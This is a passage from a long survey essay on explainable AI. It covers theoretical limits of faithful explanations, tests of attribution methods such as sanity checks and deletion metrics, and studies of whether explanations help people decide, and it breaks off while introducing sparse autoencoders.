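*Perplexity* is low when the AI gives the correct output a high probability. The inequality comes from data compression. A completely faithful explanation lets its reader calculate the probability the AI assigns to each output. The reader can then identify the correct output from a code, which is shorter when the AI gives that output a higher probability. The explanation and the code together describe the correct output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of its shortest description.

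Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. They may be right, but the inequality gives their conclusion only limited support. Writing out an output in full is one way to describe it, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a typical output. For a loan decision, which is a single yes or no, the required length is almost zero. For a chatbot, it is at most the length of a typical reply, which people can read. The inequality matters more for generated images, which can take millions of bits to describe.

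### Conflicts between reasonable demands

Some theorems show that a single explanation cannot meet certain demands at once. Suppose a bank offers loans for less than 10 years or more than 20, and refuses anything in between. Someone who asks for 14 years should hear that a shorter loan would help, and someone who asks for 16 should hear that a longer one would. It also seems reasonable that similar applicants should get similar explanations. But if the explanation is a number, negative for "shorter" and positive for "longer", then changing it gradually between these applicants means passing through zero, where the applicant gets no advice. The bank can avoid the conflict by listing both options.

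*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns inputs that are nearly copies of each other, such as monthly and annual income. A model may rely mostly on one of them and, after retraining, mostly on the other. A ranking of inputs by importance that doesn't allow ties must either change with the model or misrepresent it. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then describes the collection rather than the model that refused the applicant.

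Attribution can also credit the wrong inputs. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect which features matter locally, even when they are calculated exactly and the inputs are independent. For example, suppose a bank gives salaried applicants 100 points for a good salary and self-employed applicants 100 points for good business accounts. Everyone else gets 0. Half of all applicants are salaried, half have a good salary and half have good accounts, all independently. A salaried applicant with both a good salary and good accounts scores 50 points above average. The Shapley values assign 37.5 of those points to the salary and 12.5 to the accounts, although the accounts make no difference to any salaried applicant's score.

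The 12.5 points come from imagining that the applicant is self-employed. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the input space into regions where the same features matter and calculating each feature's importance within each region. If the bank did this separately for salaried and self-employed applicants, the accounts would be given no importance in this case.

A related criticism is weaker. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise. For example, a model might subtract one-off bonuses from total pay because only regular pay predicts repayment. The bonus then gets a non-zero attribution even if bonuses are unrelated to repayment. This attribution correctly describes the model, which does use the bonus,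 but would be wrong as a description of repayment.

### Impossible for any method, or only without assumptions?

Some of these limits hold for every possible method. An explanation that reproduces a model exactly cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that model. A number that changes gradually cannot be negative for one applicant and positive for another without passing through zero in between. In these cases, researchers have to give up one of the requirements.

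The results of Bilodeau's and Günther's groups are different because they depend on what the recipient doesn't know. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that standard training aims at prediction and doesn't guarantee the conditions they need. Developers can try to train a model that meets those conditions, or check whether an existing one does.

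They can also ask the less demanding question of whether the model would approve nearly all applicants similar to this one. Without assumptions about the model, no finite number of test runs can show that it would approve every one. But if the bank draws 300 similar applicants at random and the model approves them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the model would approve at least about 99% of such applicants. The bank needs only a definition of "similar" and random sampling to do this, not knowledge of the model's formula.

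A negative theorem of this kind counts as theory because it specifies which assumptions an inference needs. Gauss proved that no flat map can show every distance on a globe to scale. Maps are still useful, and his theorem explains why there are so many projections and why each has to distort something. The theorems about attribution likewise explain why a user can trust SHAP for one question and not for another. They are also the type of result that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* called for, since they prove that certain queries do not identify certain facts about a model.

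So far, though, the theory mostly distinguishes explanations that give some information from those that give none. The gradient of a linear function gives its slope everywhere, but the gradient of an arbitrary differentiable function is uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. If a function's slope can change only at a limited rate, β, the gradient is informative for any finite β, but Günther and colleagues cannot yet say how small β must be for the explanation to be useful in practice. Image classifiers with fairly low curvature can still be accurate, so a model may not have to be very simple to be explainable.

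## How are explanations tested against the model?

When no theorem guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model, researchers have to test it, usually without a correct answer to compare it with. For example, they can check an image classifier's labels against the labels people gave the same photographs, but they have no correct heat maps to check its explanations against, because they don't already know which pixels the classifier relied on.

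Looking at an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it describes the model accurately. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan refusal to the day of the week the applicant applied. The explanation method may have failed, or the model may really have picked up a meaningless pattern in the bank's records, and the explanation looks equally odd in both cases.

### Levels and properties

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels by how close they come to real use:

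- *Application-grounded* tests have experts do their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Explanations written by people provide a useful comparison.
- *Human-grounded* tests give lay people a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from the input and an explanation.
- *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. They calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the number of inputs that an explanation mentions.

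The third level requires the fewest resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Most tests of faithfulness belong to this level, because a person can find an explanation helpful and still be wrong about the model.

Faithfulness is only one property that a test could measure. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation.

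| Property | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation faithful to the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it separate this output from other possible outputs? |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use concepts that people understand? |
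| Compactness | How short is it? |
| Composition | Is its format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it indicate how certain it or the model's output is? |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility. Some of the properties conflict, since a more complete explanation is usually less compact.

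Nauta and colleagues also examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% measured at least one property of the explanations, and 22% included a study with people. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one property, often coherence, which does not show whether the explanation matches the model.

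Practice seems to have improved since then. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the 617 papers they examined from 2023 and 2024 claimed to evaluate faithfulness, though the two counts cover different conferences and measure different things. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

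### Randomising the model

If a method explains a model, its explanations should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests apply to *saliency maps*, the heat maps that mark which pixels influence an image classifier's output.

In the first test, the tester makes a map for a trained network, then replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, making a new map at each stage. By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so the map ought to look very different. In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its answers, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

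The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

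Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the tester had randomized several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map drops to zero almost immediately if the tester counts signs, but much of the similarity remains if the tester ignores them. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace the similarity to multiplying by the input, which copies the input's patterns into the map whatever the weights are. The refused loan applicant is an extreme case, since all three inputs are 0 and gradient times input gives three zeros for any weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

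Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the result. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it too, so its map could resemble a correct map for the trained network even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld therefore added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the right object for each trained network and both maps looked different from the random network's map. The plain gradient also passed.

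This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. With an ordinary photograph, though, a person still can't tell whether a sharp outline of a bird comes from the network or just from the picture. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) provides more evidence that the checks are easy to pass. It modified gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation so that the possible labels compete for each pixel, and the modified versions passed. The change may have improved the maps, but passing does not establish that. A method that calculated every gradient correctly but assigned each one to the wrong pixel would also pass, because its maps would still change with the model's weights.

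### Deleting inputs

Deletion tests check whether an explanation ranks the inputs correctly. The tester removes the top-ranked input, then the next, and so on, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall faster than it does when the tester removes inputs in random order.

Two common scores each use one point in this process. For an explanation's top *k* inputs,

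comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only the top *k*).

On these measures, a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model's output depended on the inputs the explanation identifies, and a low sufficiency score, meaning those inputs alone produced nearly the same output.

These scores can conflict, as they do for the reference applicant in the loan model, who has all three favourable conditions and scores 100. Income ranks first by Shapley value, with 24 against 18 each for history and debt. It ranks last by the effect of removing each condition alone, which lowers the score by 24 points for income and 36 each for history and debt. Suppose both rankings break the tie between history and debt in favour of history, and deleting a condition means setting it to 0.

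| Test | Points lost with income ranked first | Points lost with history, then debt, ranked first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top input | 24 | 36 | history first |
| Delete the top two | 60 | 36 | income first |
| Keep only the top input | 36 | 60 | income first |
| Keep only the top two | 36 | 24 | history first |

Each ranking does better twice, although both were calculated correctly. This happens because history and debt interact. Once either is deleted, deleting the other has no further effect.

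All eight kinds of applicant in the loan model are realistic, but deleting part of an input to a larger model often produces something unlike anything in its training data. When grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because it has lost something important. Nauta and colleagues describe several repairs, such as using a second network to fill in the missing region. They also report that the shape of the removed region can reveal the label, as when a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird.

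Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tried several replacement values and kept the one that harmed the model's performance least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. That is plausible, but a replacement could also do less harm because it removes less information, as when a mountain is still visible after blurring.

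### Removing inputs and retraining

One way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The tester deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the explanation found the important pixels, the new classifier should perform much worse. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that many methods fail this test or the randomisation test, and that its own method, which learns to mask parts of an image, passes both.

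The flaw is that the new classifier is a different model. In the earlier example, the bank's model uses only steady income, in a town where exactly the same people have steady incomes and permanent contracts. A correct explanation ranks income first. The tester deletes income from the records and trains a new model, which learns to use the contract instead and performs just as well. ROAR would therefore count against the correct explanation, because it measures whether the deleted inputs held information that was unavailable elsewhere in the data.

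### Planting an answer

Testers can also set up cases in which the correct explanation is known. The simplest way is to treat an interpretable model as a black box, apply an explanation method to it, and compare the result with the model's known rule. For neural networks, testers design the data instead. Nauta and colleagues describe a set of artificial flower images in which only colour separates the classes. A network that labels them almost perfectly must be using colour, so a good heat map should highlight the coloured area. Yona and Greenfeld used pictures of digits and shapes in the same way, and both of their networks reached 99% accuracy.

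The inference is weaker when the network makes more mistakes. Yona and Greenfeld also placed photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label. The maps highlighted the espresso, as hoped, but the network was only about 77% accurate, so we can be less sure that it had learned to ignore the other photograph.

Success on planted answers may also not carry over to other models. A method that can find one coloured petal might do badly on a credit model that combines hundreds of weak signals, which is the kind of model developers mostly need explained. A planted rule doesn't determine a single correct attribution either, as the loan formula showed. A tester who treated its Shapley values as the correct answer would wrongly fail a method that reported the effect of removing each input on its own.

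### Do the tests agree?

The largest recent comparison is by Saifullah and colleagues, who studied models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. They applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets, scored the explanations with 17 metrics, and calculated rank correlations between metrics of the same kind.

Five faithfulness metrics, all of which delete or replace inputs and measure the effect on the output, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth, Sensitivity-n, correlated with the other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unsuitable for their setting. They found that monotonicity is a yes-or-no score that a little noise can turn into a "no", so most explanations got the same result. Infidelity, which adds noise to the inputs and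 compares the change in output with the change that the attributions predict, gave nearly identical scores to almost all the methods. Three measures of an explanation's complexity correlated moderately with one another, at about 0.54 to 0.66.

The strong agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the metrics that replace inputs all used the same replacement values as the explanation methods. Covert's and Han's groups had already shown that a method scores better when it removes inputs in the same way as the test. Occlusion, which also removes inputs, had the best average rank for faithfulness, and this match may have helped it. The match can't fully explain the results, though, because raw attention was also among the top methods and replaces nothing. It uses the weights that a network gives to different parts of its input.

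Methods with high scores also disagreed. Saifullah and colleagues named occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients as the most consistent performers overall. They then used all three to test whether one model relied on the text or the page images in a collection of scanned documents. They took the top 10% of features in each explanation and counted how many came from each source. With raw attention, up to 80% came from the image, but integrated gradients placed most of the importance on the text. A developer who picked a method by its average rank could therefore reach either conclusion.

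Smaller studies find moderate agreement:

- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and tests how well it reproduces the black box's outputs on new cases. For a given dataset and model, the resulting ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.452 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation, an established deletion metric.
- *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared a conventional faithfulness metric with a new version of it that uses ranks. On explanations from LIME, SHAP and anchors for three credit datasets, the two versions had correlations of 0.72, 0.79 and 0.80. These are high, but the two versions were meant to measure the same thing.

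The studies correlate different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Sarpong and Commey cite an older, less favourable finding from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another, and that one metric's highest-ranked method is often another's lowest. They recommend using several different metrics and reporting where the results disagree.

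### Testing the tests

Testing the metrics raises the original difficulty again, because researchers have no correct scores to compare them with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* borrowed methods from psychometrics, where researchers check, for example, whether the questions in a personality test all measure the same trait. It concluded that the metrics do not measure a single notion of faithfulness. Chan and colleagues instead count how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above a random one. This is a sensible minimum test, because it is much easier to construct an explanation that is certainly bad than one that is certainly good. But a metric could give every random explanation a low score and still be useless for choosing between LIME and SHAP.

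Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that even a perfectly reliable metric might measure the wrong thing. They prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from either of the others. In their account, a tester of attributions makes three choices:

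1. which altered inputs to compare with the original;
2. what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
3. how to combine the results into one score.

In the loan model, the first choice alone can reverse a verdict. Suppose the tester uses each set of attributions to predict how many points the reference applicant would lose, and adds up the squared errors. If the tester removes one condition at a time, the attributions 24, 36 and 36 have no error, while the Shapley values are off by 18 points each for history and debt. If the tester also removes conditions in pairs and all together, the Shapley values have a total squared error of 1,296, compared with 2,592 for the attributions 24, 36 and 36.

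Some researchers conclude from such conflicts that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal, at least for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues think instead that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that the purpose of the explanation should complete it. For example, an applicant who can change only one thing about their finances has a reason to prefer the test with single removals. This is better than abandoning the goal, but it doesn't always lead to one answer. When Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's procedure for choosing which reasons to give in a refusal notice, they could justify some of its choices from the setting, but others remained open.

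Software makes it easier to run many tests. Quantus is a library of such metrics, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) took two faithfulness metrics from it that seemed well suited to tables. Saifullah and colleagues released torchxai, which extends an existing library called Captum. Shared code removes accidental differences between studies, but users still have to choose the settings. Some settings matter little. For two of the metrics in *DocXEval*, the methods came out in nearly the same order whether the test replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the inputs. The choice of replacement value matters far more, and changing it reversed a ranking on the digit images.

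### What a passed test shows

A passed test supports a claim about as narrow as the test. Passing a randomisation test shows that the explanation method responds to what the network has learned. Passing a deletion test shows that, in the model tested, replacing the highly ranked inputs with the particular values used changed the output more than replacing random inputs did. Recovering a planted answer shows that the method found one kind of feature in one kind of network.

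Most scores are also averages. *DocXEval* averaged over as many as 1,000 documents per dataset, and a method with an excellent average can still be wrong about a particular document. To test the explanation of a single refusal, rerunning the bank's model on an altered application gives better evidence than the method's benchmark ranking.

Researchers have no common measure of progress in explainable AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast the field with deep learning, where methods also came before theory but predictions visibly improved and researchers settled on shared benchmarks. They find no "clear empirical signal of progress" in explainability, and about 17% of the papers they examined propose another metric. Researchers can still measure improvement within a fixed setting, where one method may reliably do better than another given the same model, replacement values and question. But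 they have no reason to expect the same method to do better elsewhere. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* finds the same obstacles in methods for images, text and graphs, and casts doubt on whether these methods suit the tasks people use them for.

Nauta and colleagues see the most promise in building the metrics into training, so that developers optimise a model for good explanations as well as accuracy. This would raise the scores but make them weaker evidence. A network trained to do well on a deletion test may learn whatever that test rewards, so its developers would need a different test to show that its explanations had become more faithful.

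Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more ambitious measure in 2017, a large table with a row for each real task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method's help. Researchers could then look for patterns in the table to predict which methods would suit a new task. They could also check whether a quick calculation, such as a deletion score, predicts the figures in the cells. The table would be expensive to fill because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

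## Do the tools help the people who use them?

Most of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said that an explanation method had helped them achieve their goals. Asked how much, 15 answered "significantly", 11 "moderately" and five "slightly". One said that it had not helped at all, and the question did not apply to two. The respondents named 40 methods between them, and eight said that they had not known which to choose.

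It is less clear how they knew the methods had helped, since nearly half did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric, and only four ran a user study. Five did not check, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mainly tests whether it is plausible, rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

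The survey is also small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked in universities. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. A user's satisfaction is also weak evidence that a tool works. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that practitioners are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) mention similar evidence that explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it.

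Better instruction might prevent some of this misuse. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who had used a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most could answer questions with it, although they struggled with background concepts such as how likely each outcome is before anyone looks at a particular case. The paper recommends a well-designed tutorial with every such tool, even for experienced users.

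### Few methods face a test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mention explainable AI or a close variant. Of these, 253 also contained terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested a method with people.

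The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. Counts that did not depend on those search terms have found higher shares of studies with people, such as 22% of the papers that Nauta and colleagues examined and 11% of the conference papers in Moshkovitz's count. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at only 7%.

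Their close reading is more informative than the headline figure. Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned human evaluation or something similar, 109 had not tested their method with people. Of the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that most work in the field relies on researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is.

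### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Experiments with people can measure several kinds of success, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others. *Accuracy* is how often people make the right decision. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 80% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, and so makes 74 correct decisions. Explanations make the officer follow more of both, 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, which raises the number of correct decisions to 80. But the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, and the model alone would also have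 made 80 correct decisions. If the model were right about only 50 of the applications, the same change in behaviour would leave the officer's number of correct decisions at 65.

Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations came from studies in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. Bansal and colleagues found that in nearly every case the AI would have done better still on its own. Four of the studies they reviewed show this pattern.

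| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% correct | 74.6% correct |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% correct | 75% correct | 73% correct |
| Judging nutrition | 46% correct | 75% correct | 74% correct |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

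Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that people had a chance to add something. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential passages that either LIME or an expert had picked. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument, because no automated method produced reasonable explanations.

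On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either, and on the reviews the expert's highlights did no better than the AI's.

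These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right about 84% of the beer reviews, a gain of one percentage point on those reviews would roughly cancel a loss of five points on the rest. On the book reviews, people with explanations were more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

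Bansal and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the AI presented arguments for both answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not match their results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this two-sided explanation with an expert's highlights rated the help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked.

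### Can people correct a model they can read?

People might do better with an interpretable model, since they can follow how it reaches its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear formula. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the formula varied. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and the weight it gave to each fact was either shown or hidden, as in a black box.

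In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the people who saw how the two-fact formula worked were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-fact formula's predictions without seeing how it worked. Following the two-fact formula more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because it priced ordinary apartments better than they did.

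Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

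The last two experiments suggest that information overload was the cause. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the formula, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual. Someone busy working through the formula can easily overlook that three bathrooms are unusual for a one-bedroom apartment. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch errors may therefore gain more from warning them that an applicant is unusual than from showing them the model's coefficients.

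The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professionals might behave differently. But the experiments show that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are separate skills, even when the model only adds up a few numbers.

### Later experiments and meta-analyses

Later trials have mostly had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit.

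Explanations in fluent prose don't seem to help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large language model explained predictions in more or less persuasive terms. The explanations didn't meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on its right ones, and sometimes more. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide. According to the paper, a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues also found that older kinds of explanation often improved decisions no more than the AI's predictions did alone.

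Two broader meta-analyses found that people and AI working together do worse, on average, than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and read new studies with minimal human involvement, found a shortfall of 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference does not show that the combinations have got worse.

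Neither average is about explanations in particular, but Vaccaro and colleagues' results indicate that an explanation would have to show people when to defer to the AI as well as when to object. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People must then have been overruling good advice or adding errors of their own.

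Individual experiments vary more than the averages suggest. Of 107 published user experiments on explanations, some found that explanations improved performance, and others found that they made no difference or did harm. Lee and Chew, for example, found in 2023 that counterfactual explanations made both experts and lay people less likely to rely too heavily on an AI. Counterfactuals had not helped participants in van der Waa's experiment predict a system, so people can benefit from explanations without learning to predict the system. But only a small share of the 107 experiments measured task performance, while trust was one of the most common outcomes measured. Many also used mock-ups instead of working AI systems so that researchers could control their accuracy.

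*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the variation. It argues that an explanation can improve decisions only if it contains information about the right answer that the person is not already using. Its re-analysis of two earlier studies supports this. In a study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In a study where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations contained little that people did not already know, and they barely helped. For example, highlighting "delicious" in a beer review tells readers nothing new, because they already know the word is praise.

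This suggests first watching people do the task without explanations, finding out what they miss, and choosing explanations that supply it. The success with deceptive texts calls for some caution, though. In the two studies of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people working alone were right only 51% and 55% of the time, close to guessing, while the AI was right more than 86% of the time. On such a task, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will improve their accuracy, whether or not it informs them.

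### Finding faults in models

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

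The fault in that experiment was planted and easy to see in a picture. A second experiment came closer to real debugging because it used the classifier that had learned to recognise posts about atheism from words in message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who were not experts in machine learning, showed them LIME's explanations and asked which words the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on web pages from a different source.

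That result is stronger evidence than a user's opinion, because the repaired model performed better on new data. But it does not show that LIME was necessary, since a simple word count would also have shown that "Posting" appeared almost only in the atheism class. The test of an explanation method is whether it finds faults that simpler checks miss or find only later.

An interpretable model can expose a fault in the data too. In the pneumonia example, researchers noticed the misleading link between asthma and low risk because a rule-based model, trained on the same records as the neural network, had learned it as a rule they could read. They decided the neural network was too risky to use on patients because it might have learned other misleading patterns that nobody had noticed.

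Developers also use explanations for more routine checks. For example, fraud is rare, so developers often add artificial cases to the training data, which might distort what the model learns. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers on the development and operation of machine-learning systems, describes studies of fraud detection and medical diagnosis that used explanations to look for such distortion. In these studies, the most important inputs stayed the same and the models performed better. But the review finds much less research on using explanations during training and pre-release audits than on using them for models already in use, and concludes that researchers have not sufficiently tested whether the methods are reliable.

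The published successes may make the tools look more useful than they are, since Ribeiro and colleagues were testing their own method and a search that finds no faults is less interesting to publish. But a company that repairs a faulty model also has little reason to publish the story. Nobody can therefore estimate from these cases how often explanations find real faults.

There is still good reason to expect explanations to work better in debugging than in decisions about individual cases. A developer can remove the input that an explanation makes look suspicious, retrain the model and measure the result, so a misleading explanation wastes some time. A loan officer has to decide on an application without any such test, so a misleading explanation may lead the officer to refuse the applicant a loan.

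The evidence supports giving explanations to developers as leads to check, and using simple models when people need to predict what a model will do. Before using explanations in decisions about individual cases, a bank should test whether its own loan officers decide better with them than with only the model's recommendation and confidence. The experiments on reviews and apartment prices are weak evidence on whether explanations help applicants. Researchers would have to follow people who acted on an explanation and see whether they got the loan.

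## Does the study of language models' internals supply a theory?

Feature attribution suits a model that turns a few inputs into one score. A chatbot writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 500, a complete attribution would contain about 175,000 numbers, too many for anyone to read. Adding them up would hide which part of the prompt influenced which part of the answer.

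The numbers would also leave out the steps between input and output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". An attribution method might credit "legs", "spins" and "webs", but because "spider" isn't in the prompt, it would not show whether the model first identified the animal as a spider or simply associated webs with the number eight.

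Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such steps inside the network. They ask what its internal numbers represent, how these numbers affect one another, and how changing them affects the output.

### Features and circuits

The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are its *activations*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Two hypotheses together would explain this. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The *superposition hypothesis* is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

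A sparse autoencoder, the second network mentioned earlier among concept-based methods, tries to separate the concepts again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual design. From a list of activations *x*, the autoencoder calculates

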